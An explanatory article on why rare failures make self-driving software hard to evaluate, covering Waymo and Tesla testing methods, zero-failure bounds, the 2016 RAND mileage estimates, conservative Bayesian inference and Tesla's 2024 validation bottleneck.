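# Evaluation bottlenecks in self-driving cars and AI agents: why rare failures take so much testing to measure

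## How self-driving software is tested and how rare failures are counted

A self-driving system is software that steers, accelerates and brakes a car, using cameras and, in many designs, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light). Before releasing each new version, developers need to know whether it is safe enough for the road and whether it is better than the old one. They judge both largely by counting failures, which becomes harder as the software improves.

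If a test car drives 500 miles a day and its software fails once every 100 miles on average, it will have about five failures a day, enough for a rough estimate of the failure rate. If the software fails once every million miles, the average wait for a single failure is about five and a half years. A day without a failure is then very weak evidence of how safe the software is, because software that fails ten times as often would almost certainly have had none that day either.

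The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit of exposure. Exposure is the amount of use that the failure count covers, usually measured in miles for cars.

### From data to release

Driving software now learns much of its behaviour from examples, so development runs in a cycle. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the cycle at Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. A model called the Critic flags poor behaviour in records of the fleet's driving. Waymo then generates better alternatives for those moments and trains the software on them. The retrained software reaches the road only after the Critic has checked in a simulator that the fix worked and the software has then passed a safety review.

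Tesla can draw on far more driving because it sells its cars to the public. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, explained in *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) that the fleet produces more data than the company could store, so automatic triggers select the unusual moments. He named three hard problems in building a self-driving system and called evaluation the hardest. A model's outputs can closely match recorded human driving, yet the model can still drive badly once its own actions determine what happens next.

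After training, developers choose which candidate version to release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria that Waymo applies to a candidate, including cybersecurity and predicted collision rates at each level of severity. Reviewers also see what Waymo calls a hillclimbing report, a set of indicators that staff can measure often and compare between releases. Approval requires a gradual rollout and a cap on the miles the fleet may drive, which limits the damage if the prediction was wrong. The paper omits the target values, so outsiders cannot work out how much evidence a release needs.

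### Where the evidence comes from

Supervised road driving puts the candidate software in control of a real car while a trained operator sits ready to take over. It is realistic, but when the operator takes over, nobody sees whether a crash would have followed. Waymo therefore simulates the seconds after the operator stepped in, as Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) describe in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, did this for 6.1 million miles of driving and listed the simulated contacts alongside the real ones.

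In shadow mode, a human drives while the new software runs in the background without touching the controls. Tesla said in a letter to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International in 2018, that hundreds of thousands of customers' cars were running such tests. This method can test software on a large amount of real driving at little risk, but the car goes wherever the human steers it, so the software never has to deal with the results of its own choices.

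Simulation comes in two main forms. Replaying recorded traffic takes few resources, but the other cars don't react to the tested car. In a closed-loop simulation, they do. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) reports tens of billions of simulated miles and describes closed-loop simulation as essential for testing rare events. Tesla also reruns old failures with new software, as Elluswamy showed with a car that had once passed too close to a pedestrian. The results of these simulations are only as good as the simulator's model of how other people behave, which Webb and colleagues acknowledged to be uncertain.

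On a closed track, testers can stage a dangerous encounter with real vehicles and repeat it. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) ranks public roads as the least controllable setting and closed tracks as more controllable. Track tests also help check the simulator's accuracy. Waymo uses them to check, for instance, that a hard stop in simulation matches the real car's stop under the same braking.

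The last stage is driverless service, which produces rider-only miles, meaning miles driven on public roads with no human driver in the vehicle. Waymo argues that nothing can substitute for these miles, because human supervisors may unconsciously correct situations that the software would have handled badly. Waymo has an interest in saying so, since it has more than 200 million such miles, but the argument seems right. However, a software version drives these miles only after someone has approved it, so the results come too late to inform that decision, though they can later support it or count against it.

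### Interventions, crashes, injuries and deaths

Developers can count different events as failures, such as crashes, injuries or deaths, and some are much rarer than others. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, gives the rates for American drivers as 190 reported crashes, 77 reported injuries and 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. That is about one reported crash every 530,000 miles, one reported injury every 1.3 million miles and one death every 92 million miles.

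Interventions, in which a human takes over from the software or corrects it, are much more common than accidents. Many reports call them disengagements. According to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021), the manufacturer with the lowest rate in California in 2019 had 76 per million miles, or about one every 13,000 miles. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) cites an earlier analysis of Californian reports that found one accident for every 178 disengagements. Counting interventions therefore gives a usable number after a small fraction of the driving needed to count accidents.

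*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) argues that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. Nervous operators take over when nothing is wrong or when the ride is merely uncomfortable. Other dangers go unnoticed because, by luck, they have no consequences. As the software improves, operators who rarely need to act pay less attention and trust the car more, so interventions can fall partly because supervision has got worse. A company under pressure to report a low rate also has a reason to lower it without improving the driving.

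Software that needs fewer interventions can still be more likely to crash without them. Suppose version A needs an intervention every 1,000 miles, and one in 200 of those interventions prevents a crash. Version B needs one every 2,000 miles, but one in 50 prevents a crash. B needs half as many interventions per mile, but without them it would crash twice as often, once every 100,000 miles instead of once every 200,000.

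The rate of harm equals the rate of the hazardous behaviour multiplied by the probability that the behaviour leads to harm. Testers can therefore estimate the rate of a rare harm from the rate of a more frequent behaviour, if they know that probability and it stays the same when the software changes. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, reviewed methods that use this kind of calculation to shorten road tests. They found no established way to adjust probabilities taken from an earlier system when those probabilities depend on the system itself.

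Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. Developers choose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, so a disengagement rate mixes the quality of the software with the difficulty of the driving (Lin, Guo and colleagues, *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, 2026). In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the California DMV warns that its annual reports "are not designed for comparative analysis across companies". The DMV proposed replacing disengagements with other measures, including hard braking, which it defined as a loss of at least 3 metres per second at a deceleration above 5 metres per second squared, lasting at least half a second, on roads with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The reporting rules adopted in April 2026 cover hard braking, system failures and immobilised vehicles, among other measures (California DMV, *New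 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). A braking threshold does not depend on how readily an operator takes over, but it is still a proxy, because good drivers sometimes need to brake hard.

### The Poisson model

Whatever the measure, the same simple model connects a count of failures to a failure rate. If software fails at a rate of r per mile and drives n miles, the expected number of failures is rn. The Poisson distribution then gives the probability of seeing exactly k failures:

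P(k) = e^(−rn) × (rn)^k / k!

ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of driving functions, uses this model in a worked example on automatic emergency braking. Betschinske and colleagues take that example as their baseline. The model requires three assumptions, all of which are hard to meet in real testing.

- **The rate is constant.** Every software update may change it. Zhao and colleagues defend a constant rate as a first approximation in some cases, for example where a separate and unchanging safety system catches most of the main software's errors. After a major retraining, or a move to another country, they treat the rate as a new unknown.
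- **Failures are independent.** One failure should not make another more likely. If a hundred cars meet the same confusing roadworks on the same morning, their failures arrive in a bunch, and the count carries less information than its size suggests.
- **The exposure is representative.** The test miles have to resemble the miles the software will drive in service. A million miles of empty motorway reveal little about city junctions. The problem is worst for the long tail, the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together make up a substantial share of failures.

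Elluswamy prefers a hand-picked set of difficult cases to random samples full of "boring highway driving". Such a set violates the last assumption by design. It is good for exposing weaknesses, but the share of cases the software fails is not a failure rate per mile.

### The zero-failure bound

The most favourable result a test can produce is no failures at all. Setting k = 0 in the formula leaves P(0) = e^(−rn), the chance that software with failure rate r survives n miles by luck or merit. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the tester drives far enough that software failing at rate r would have had only a 5% chance of a clean record:

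e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and n ≈ 3/r

For a rate of 1 failure in 1,000 miles, that means 3,000 failure-free miles, which the single car from the opening example covers in six days. For 1 in 1,000,000, it means 3 million miles, which would take the same car more than sixteen years. The rule also gives an upper bound on the failure rate. After n miles without a failure, the highest rate still consistent with the record is about 3/n, which is called the zero-failure bound.

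California's new rules require a company to test for 50,000 miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to deploy light vehicles commercially. Completing 50,000 miles without a failure supports an upper bound of about one failure per 17,000 miles. If a failure means a reported crash, software within that bound could still crash about thirty times as often as a human driver. The mileage requirement alone can therefore screen out only very poor systems, and the state also requires a structured safety case.

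As Zhao and colleagues explain, "95% confidence" means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the car would complete the test without a failure at most 5% of the time. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the car is safe. Calculating that probability also requires a prior belief about how safe the car is, and that belief needs its own evidence.

### Power and precision

A high confidence level limits the chance of passing software that fails too often. Statistical power, the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when the difference is real, relates to the opposite mistake of rejecting software that is good enough. The zero-failure test often makes this mistake. Software with half the permitted failure rate, r, averages 1.5 failures over the required 3/r miles and has only a 22% chance of finishing without one. Even software with a tenth of the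 permitted rate fails the test about one time in four. Testers can allow one failure and keep 95% confidence, but they must plan for that in advance and drive about 4.7/r miles.

Estimating a failure rate takes even more driving than bounding it. For a Poisson count of x failures, the standard error is √x, so the relative error is 1/√x. The relative error therefore depends only on the number of failures seen. It is 50% with 4 failures, 20% with 25, and 10% with 100. Collecting 100 failures takes 100,000 miles if the software fails once every 1,000 miles, and 100 million miles if it fails once every million.

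Telling two versions apart is harder still if the improvement is small. Suppose the new version fails 10% less often, and both drive the same distance. If the old version has m failures, the expected gap is 0.1m, with a standard error of √(1.9m). For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the expected gap must be 2.8 standard errors, which gives m ≈ 1,500. If the new version halved the failure rate, m would need to be only about 50.

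| Failure rate of the current version | Failure-free miles for the 95% bound | Miles to see about 100 failures | Miles per version to detect a 10% improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10,000 | 150,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 100 million | 1.5 billion |

Running both versions through the same recorded situations removes some of the random variation from the comparison and can reduce these numbers substantially, but it covers only situations that someone has recorded or thought to simulate.

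### The evaluation bottleneck

As failures become rarer, the figures in every column of the table grow in proportion, but training time doesn't have to grow at the same pace. A developer may eventually be able to produce new versions faster than it can test whether they are improvements. It then has an evaluation bottleneck, which means that the speed of testing, not training, limits progress. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in 2024 that his company had reached this point.

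Whether a developer is in that state depends on the size of its fleet and on which failures it cares about. A hundred cars driving 500 miles a day each would need two months to cover 3 million miles. Waymo's fleet drives millions of miles a week, so it could cover that distance in a week or two if every car ran the same version. Kalra and Paddock estimate that demonstrating reliability on injuries and deaths would take hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles.

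Fixing the failures a test finds makes testing take longer. Under the procedure Betschinske and colleagues describe, any failure ends a zero-failure test. The tester may not drive further to make up for the failure, because that would raise the chance of passing bad software. If the failure is serious enough, the developer has to modify the system and start a new test from zero. The developer also can't rely on a long record of steady improvement. Zhao and colleagues warn that any update can make the software worse, and a forecast based on the trend will miss this until the next failure happens.

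## The 2016 RAND estimate of the miles needed to prove safety

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their report in 2016, Google's test fleet of 55 cars, the forerunner of Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, two of them with injuries. Human drivers would average one reported injury and about 0.014 deaths over that distance. The record was too short to tell whether the cars were safer than human drivers on injuries or deaths, and the report calculated how many miles would be enough.

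The number of miles needed depends on the aim, and Kalra and Paddock calculated it for three: showing, from a record with no failures, that the failure rate is below some benchmark; measuring the failure rate to a given precision; and showing that the cars fail less often than human drivers.

### Deaths, injuries and crashes

For the record with no failures, their calculation amounts to the zero-failure bound. At 95% confidence and the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, it gives

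n = −ln(0.05) / (1.09×10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

The required distance depends heavily on the confidence level. It is 64 million miles at 50% confidence, which carmakers sometimes accept for components, and about 420 million at 99%.

To measure the death rate to within 20%, again at 95% confidence, a test would have to run until about 96 people had died, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the human death rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles.

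To show an improvement, Kalra and Paddock suppose that the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. The required distance is the cars' death rate multiplied by the square of 1.645 (the 95% threshold for a one-sided test) divided by the gap between the two rates:

n = 0.872×10⁻⁸ × (1.645 / (1.09×10⁻⁸ − 0.872×10⁻⁸))² ≈ 5 billion miles

Over that distance, the cars would average 43 deaths and human drivers 54. That gap is just large enough to pass the test, so cars that really are 20% safer would pass half the time, which is a power of 50%. Raising the power to 80% means replacing 1.645 with 1.645 + 0.842, which increases the distance to 11 billion miles.

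The same formulas give the figures for injuries and crashes. The years in brackets assume 100 cars driving at an average of 25 miles per hour, 24 hours a day, all year.

| What the miles have to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no worse than the human one, with no failures | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million (2 months) | 1.6 million (1 month) |
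| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million (5.7 years) | 51 million (2.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, 50% power | 5 billion (225 years) | 70 million (3.2 years) | 28 million (1.3 years) |
| Rate 20% better than the human one, 80% power | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million (7.3 years) | 65 million (3 years) |

The published figures all follow from the formulas, apart from small rounding differences. The injury and crash figures at 50% power are new calculations with the same formula. Showing a smaller improvement takes many more miles. If the cars' death rate were only 5% lower than that of human drivers, showing this with 80% power would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years with the same fleet.

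The report also plots very large improvements, for which its formula underestimates the miles needed. The formula uses a normal approximation that Kalra and Paddock recommend only when they expect more than 30 failures. For cars that are 90% safer, it gives about 70 million miles, but even cars that caused no deaths would have to drive 275 million miles to show that they beat the human rate. Correcting the underestimate would strengthen their conclusion that developers "cannot drive their way to safety".

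That conclusion applies to deaths and injuries. According to the report, crash rates can be compared this way, though it may take years. The report recommends adding simulation, accelerated testing and staged scenarios to road driving. Because some uncertainty is likely to remain even then, it also suggests pilot schemes and regulations that change as evidence comes in.

### The fleet and the human benchmark

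A hundred cars driving around the clock would cover 21.9 million miles a year, or about 420,000 a week. Kalra and Paddock considered this an aggressive assumption, since no known fleet was that large. Waymo's fleet now drives several times as many miles a year, so the distances in the table are now more useful than the estimates in years.

In 2025, the software researcher Derek Jones called the 400-year calculation "just silly" on a mailing list for safety engineers. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that the report is about whether to allow mass use in the first place, so it makes sense to assume a small test fleet. Aviation regulators face the same difficulty when they certify a new type of airliner. Most earlier types turned out to have few accidents,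 but regulators have to judge whether the new one will too.

Strigini seems right about a car that has to be approved before anyone rides in it. A company can have 100,000 cars on the road before approval only if its customers supervise them, and the customers would then prevent some of the crashes that testers need to count.

The human death rate is uncertain, but Kalra and Paddock treat it as a known constant, which they admit is optimistic. Many injuries and crashes go unreported, and estimates cited in the paper would raise the human rates to 103 injuries and 382 crashes per 100 million miles. The death rate also fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Treating the human rate as an estimate would increase the required miles.

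The latest death rate comes from NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a November 2026 release by the federal road safety agency. It estimates 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. Putting that into the failure-free calculation gives

n = −ln(0.05) / (1.02×10⁻⁸) ≈ 294 million miles

The 100-car fleet would need 13.4 years to drive this far, almost a year longer than in the original calculation. However, a half-year rate can differ from the full-year rate. NHTSA put the first half of 2025 at 1.05, while TRIP's *Addressing Americas Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026) gives 1.10 for the whole year, almost exactly the 2013 figure. The test would have been easier to pass in 2021, when about 217 million miles would have been enough, but only because human drivers had got worse and the rate had reached 1.38.

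### The stopping rule in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 includes a worked example on automatic emergency braking that uses the failure-free calculation to decide when a road test can end. The dangerous behaviour in the example is braking for no reason, which can cause a rear-end collision. Betschinske and colleagues reconstruct the calculation step by step.

The tester starts with the rate at which human drivers have rear-end collisions, which comes from traffic statistics, and can make it stricter with a safety factor. The result is the accepted rate, A. The required distance is then

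τ = −ln(α) / A

where α is the highest acceptable chance of passing a system whose true rate is worse than A. Setting α at 5% gives the familiar 3/A. The system passes if it drives the whole distance without once braking for no reason. This is cautious, because the example counts every needless braking as if it had caused a collision.

After a failure, the developer may have to change the system and start again from zero miles, and each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck. A system that fails at exactly the accepted rate has a 5% chance of completing the distance without a failure. If the developer's changes don't change that rate, the system has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 attempts. A pass by the fourteenth version is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a pass by the first, unless there is other reason to think the changes worked.

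Restarting the test after each failure can add many miles even for good software. If a system fails at rate r, and each repair leaves that rate unchanged, the average distance needed to complete the first clean run of length τ is (e^(rτ) − 1)/r. Tested against the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, cars with half that rate would average about 640 million miles to complete a run of 275 million without a death. Cars ten times safer than human drivers would still average about 320 million.

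After a repair, it can be necessary to discard all the miles driven before it, even though most of the software is the same. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain why in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A repair can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could make the software. The only way they saw to become confident in a repair was to run the software for a long time without seeing a failure caused by the repair.

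For cars with more automation, the ISO calculation produces distances too long for anyone to drive. According to Betschinske and colleagues, a draft of another standard, ISO/TS 5083, covers cars that drive themselves but may ask a human to take back control, and proposes roughly as much road testing for them as today's driver-assistance systems receive. That distance is practical, but it can't show a very low failure rate by itself, so most of the evidence would have to come from other sources. Betschinske and colleagues also compared ten ways of reducing the required driving and found that none could fully replace it.

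### Earlier results from aviation

Software engineers had reached a similar conclusion more than twenty years before the RAND report. In civil aviation, the most critical systems must have less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

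Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test software with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software fails on average once every 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Running 10,000 copies in parallel would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure, and one failure is far too few for a reliable estimate.

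Extrapolating from the bugs that developers have already fixed doesn't make the testing practical. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment, in which researchers had measured a program's failure rate after each repair. If the trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running. Testing faster than real time didn't solve the problem either, because flight-control software already processes ten or more inputs a second and can't run much faster.

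Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in tests of a real command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Returns diminish because developers find and fix the frequent faults first, which leaves the rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that nobody had a way to validate complex software to the reliability aviation required, even by combining tests with other evidence.

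Cars have an easier target than aircraft. At 25 miles per hour, the death rate for human driving is about 2.7 deaths per 10 million hours, around 270 times the rate the aviation requirement allows. Car companies can also put many more vehicles on the road than an aircraft maker can test. The 1993 results therefore don't rule out using road tests to show that a self-driving car matches the human death rate, but the same arithmetic explains why this takes so long.

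### Conservative Bayesian inference

Strigini agrees that the RAND conclusion holds if distance driven without accidents is the only evidence. He objects that it never is, because "nobody would develop a vehicle without abundant precautions". By the time a car reaches public roads, its developer has reviewed the design, run simulations and tested the parts. He thinks the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had.

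Bayesian statistics is designed for this kind of question. An assessor starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as test results come in. But hardly anyone can justify a complete prior. When a test has few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior's details, so a convenient prior can make a car look safe on very little evidence.

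Zhao, Strigini and colleagues use a method called conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor claims only what the evidence supports, such as "I am 90% confident that the failure rate meets our engineering goal". Many priors fit that statement, and the method reports the least favourable conclusion that any of them gives after the test.

Suppose that software is permitted to fail at most once per million miles, and that the developer's goal was once per 100 million. Before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the software meets the goal. Now imagine 100 programs, each equally likely to be the one in the car. In the worst case, 90 of them only just meet the goal, and the other 10 fail slightly more often than the limit allows. This is the worst case because programs just over the limit are the hardest to catch, while much worse ones would probably fail early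 in the test.

After a million miles, each good program has a 99% chance of having had no failures, and each bad one has a 37% chance. On average, about 89 good programs and 3.7 bad ones would have had no failures. If the car has had none, the assessor can be 89/(89 + 3.7) = 96% confident that its software is within the limit. The zero-failure test would need 3 million miles to reach 95% confidence, although "confidence" means something different in that test.

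If the assessor had been only 10% confident at the start, about 10 good programs and 33 bad ones would be left after the same million miles. The assessor would then be 23% confident, and would need 5.2 million miles to reach 95%.

With no failures, the general formula for 95% confidence is approximately

n = ln(19 × (1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

where θ is the prior confidence, ε is the engineering goal and p is the rate the assessor wants to rule out. Zhao and colleagues apply the method to the RAND problem with a goal of one hundredth of the human death rate. With 90% prior confidence, the cars need 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. With 10%, they need 476 million. They had already published the comparison between 69 and 275 million in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019).

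The formula also shows how much the required mileage depends on the assessor's prior confidence. At 50% prior confidence, it gives 273 million miles, almost the same as the RAND figure, while at 95% it gives zero because the assessor was already confident enough before any testing.

### What prior evidence can't save

The saving depends on someone being able to justify that 90%. In the RAND example, the assessor has to be 90% confident that the cars will cause no more than one death in about 9 billion miles. Road testing couldn't establish this, because showing such a rate from driving alone would take more than 27 billion miles without a death.

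Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from a separate safety system, such as one that can bring the car to a safe stop. This system can be simple enough for engineers to check with conventional methods. The suggestion is plausible for some failures, but a simple system won't recognise every danger that the main software misses. Strigini accepts that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after a test depends heavily on confidence before it.

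The method also can't support a claim that the software is safer than the engineering goal, however far the cars drive. The assessor said only that the software probably meets the goal, so the least favourable prior never assumes it is better. For claims close to the goal, the method needs many more miles than the classical calculation.

A single death can make the method require more miles than a classical test. With one death and the same 90% prior, the method requires about 1.6 billion miles in total to show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. A classical test that allowed for one death from the start would need about 435 million.

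This is because the prior allows for good software being almost perfect. Zhao and colleagues set the lowest possible rate at one death per million billion miles. Software that good would almost never kill anyone, so in the worst case a death is very strong evidence that the car has the bad software. The distance depends on that lowest rate, which is hard to know. Making the rate a thousand times higher reduces the distance from 1.6 billion miles to about 0.9 billion.

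In an example with 43 deaths, Zhao and colleagues find that it takes 79 billion miles to show a death rate below 0.872 per 100 million miles. A better comparison for this figure is the 6.4 billion miles they calculate for the same claim using a flat prior, which treats all failure rates as equally likely at the start. They compare it with RAND's 5 billion miles, which is unfair because those miles show only that the rate is below 1.09.

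### Carrying evidence over to a new version

Developers update their software often, so they would like the miles driven by an old version to count towards the new one. Zhao and colleagues calculate when they can. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim that it is no worse than human drivers. How far the new version has to drive to support the same claim depends on how confident the assessor is that the update didn't make the software worse:

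| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last figure is more than twice the 69 million that the old version needed, because the assessor started with 90% confidence that the old version met the engineering goal but has only 80% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one. If the assessor has independent reasons to trust the new version, it may be better to test it from scratch. The same calculation applies when a company moves unchanged software to another city.

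A longer record for the old version helps only up to a point. If the old version drives an enormous distance without a death, the worst remaining possibility is that it was almost perfectly safe and the update made it much less safe. The new version then has to drive further to rule that out.

For a developer with frequent releases, even a 1% doubt about each one would mean driving 19 million miles per release, which would take the 100-car fleet more than ten months. Prior evidence can shorten the wait for each version, but only if the developer can reliably check that an update did no harm, which itself requires an evaluation.

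### Missing details in failure records

The calculations so far treat all failures of the same severity alike. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines what happens when a record shows that the software failed but not how.

Their example is a monitor inside the car that allows or stops each planned manoeuvre. It can fail by stopping a safe manoeuvre or by allowing a dangerous one. The missing detail can make a huge difference to the evidence required after one failure, but it has no effect before then.

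Suppose the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. To restore the assessor's confidence, it would need roughly 10 billion more correct decisions if the analysis ignores the type of mistake, but could need about 10 trillion if the analysis takes the type into account. If the assessor can't say how rare each type of mistake could realistically be, no number of correct decisions is enough.

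This happens for much the same reason that one death has such a large effect in the earlier example. A good monitor might sometimes stop a safe manoeuvre but almost never allow a dangerous one, so allowing a dangerous one is strong evidence that a monitor isn't good. A record that labels both types of error "failure" omits this evidence, so an analysis meant to be cautious can be too optimistic. When the type is unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination of types and using the lowest result.

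They also looked at the assumption that each decision is independent of the one before. If the assessor has any doubt about this, the worst-case confidence rises at first as correct decisions accumulate but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without mistakes could mean that the driving conditions stayed easy.

These results are worst cases for illustrative targets, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert the monitor's mistakes into crashes per mile. The results also apply only between significant software updates. If the monitor made ten decisions a second, 1,000 cars driving day and night would need almost three years to record 900 billion decisions on one version of the software.

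## Tesla in 2024: when testing replaced training compute as the limit

Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars must drive before their safety can be compared with that of human drivers. Developers more often need to choose between two versions of their own software. In 2024, Musk said that choosing between versions had become the main limit on progress with Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software. Tesla sells FSD to car owners, who must supervise it and take over when necessary.

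### From training to validation

Less than a year earlier, Tesla had blamed a shortage of computing power for holding back self-driving. On its third-quarter 2023 earnings call, it called training "the fundamental limiting factor," according to CapEdge's transcript. The company had just completed a cluster of 10,000 H100s, Nvidia's chips for training AI models.

By April 2024, Tesla had about 35,000 H100s running and expected to have about 85,000 by the end of the year. Musk told investors that the company was "no longer training constrained", according to Rev's *Tesla Q1 2024 Earnings Conference Call* (2024).

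Musk wrote on X on 7 May 2024 that the limit had been training compute, but "now it is validation, as the interventions are so rare" (quoted in Visconti, 2024, *Very little of Tesla FSD distance driven is actually useful for training*). Validation here means testing whether a new version is good enough. Musk added that only about one mile in 10,000 was useful for training.

Musk gave a fuller explanation at Tesla's shareholder meeting that June, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Says Tesla FSD AI Having Exactly The Problem I Thought*. He said that as the system improves, "it gets harder to figure out which AI model is better", because the car drives thousands of miles between interventions. He called testing the biggest limit, ahead of training and data.

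Musk was promoting a product, and his complaint that interventions are too rare also implies that the product works well. But the statistical part of his claim is easy to check.

### Comparing two versions

Suppose version A needs an intervention every 10,000 miles on average and version B every 12,000. Tesla drives each version for n miles and compares the number of interventions.

It is convenient to work with the logarithm of the ratio between the counts. If A needs an intervention every a miles and B every b miles, the standard error of that logarithm is about √((a + b)/n). For 95% confidence and 80% power, the true value, ln(b/a), has to be 1.96 + 0.842 standard errors from zero. Squaring that sum gives 7.85, so

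n = 7.85 × (a + b) / (ln(b/a))²

If version A goes 10,000 miles between interventions and version B goes 12,000, this gives about 5.2 million miles of testing per version. If B went 20,000 miles between interventions instead, about 490,000 miles per version would be enough.

Both distances grow in proportion to the rarity of interventions:

| Miles per intervention, version A | Miles per version if B goes 20% further | Miles per version if B goes twice as far |
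|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52,000 | 4,900 |
| 1,000 | 520,000 | 49,000 |
| 10,000 | 5.2 million | 490,000 |
| 100,000 | 52 million | 4.9 million |

In every row, detecting the 20% gain takes about 520 interventions with A and 430 with B, however long they take to collect.

Whether testing takes longer than training depends on who does the driving. On the April 2024 call, Elluswamy said that training took a few weeks and that Tesla had hundreds of test drivers in different cities. Tesla doesn't publish their mileage, but if 300 of them drove 200 miles a day each, they would cover 60,000 miles a day and need 87 days to drive 5.2 million miles with one version.

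At that pace, detecting a 20% gain takes longer than three weeks of training if interventions happen less often than about once every 2,400 miles. Musk's "thousands of miles" is in that range, so his claim is plausible if his figure was right.

Elluswamy said that Tesla trained hundreds of networks a week. If 200 candidate networks were exactly as good as the current version, about five would still look significantly better by luck. Tesla would have to test those again or require stronger evidence from the start, and either would take more driving.

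### How a fix creates a new fault

Musk said the choice was also hard because Tesla could end up with "one model that eliminates one problem, but creates another problem". Two years earlier, CleanTechnica's editor, Zachary Shahan, had suspected this was why FSD sometimes got significantly worse, and he called it the see-saw problem.

This risk comes from how Tesla now builds the software. With FSD version 12, the company replaced hand-written driving rules with a neural network trained on video of human driving. Elluswamy told investors that engineers no longer specify how far to turn the wheel and instead add examples of a failure to the training data for the network to learn from. But retraining adjusts parameters that the network uses in many situations, so examples meant to improve left turns can also change how the car merges. Musk described versions 12.4 and 12.5 as each close to a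 total retrain, which makes it hard to apply evidence from one version to the next.

Suppose half of version A's interventions happen on left turns, one every 20,000 miles. Retraining eliminates the left-turn interventions but creates a fault at roundabouts that causes one intervention every 30,000 miles. Version B then needs an intervention every 12,000 miles overall, the same 20% gain as before. If the roundabout fault instead caused one every 15,000 miles, B would need an intervention about every 8,600 miles overall, which is worse than A.

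A test of left turns gives a perfect result in both cases. Driving 90,000 miles would give Tesla a 95% chance of seeing the rarer roundabout fault at least once, but one sighting isn't enough to estimate reliably how often the fault occurs. To find out whether the update helped overall, Tesla needs a measure that covers all the driving.

### Shadow mode, hard intersections and simulation

Tesla tries to avoid most of that driving by testing in stages. As Elluswamy described it in April 2024, the company first tests candidate builds in simulation and on millions of recorded clips, including emergencies such as a person jumping out in front of the car. Test drivers then try the new build, followed by about 2,000 employees and finally customers, while Tesla monitors critical events across the fleet.

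Shadow mode adds test miles without letting the new software control the car. In June, Musk described loading each of two models into 100,000 customers' cars and adding up the differences between what the model would have done and what the driver did. The model with the smaller total looks better. If each car drove 30 miles a day, each model would be tested over 5.2 million miles in less than two days.

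But because a human is already driving, those miles contain disagreements between the model and the driver instead of interventions, and many disagreements are harmless. A model that always drives slightly further right than most people could accumulate more total disagreement than one that imitates people almost perfectly but once fails to brake for a child. Tesla can give dangerous disagreements more weight, but then it needs another way to identify them.

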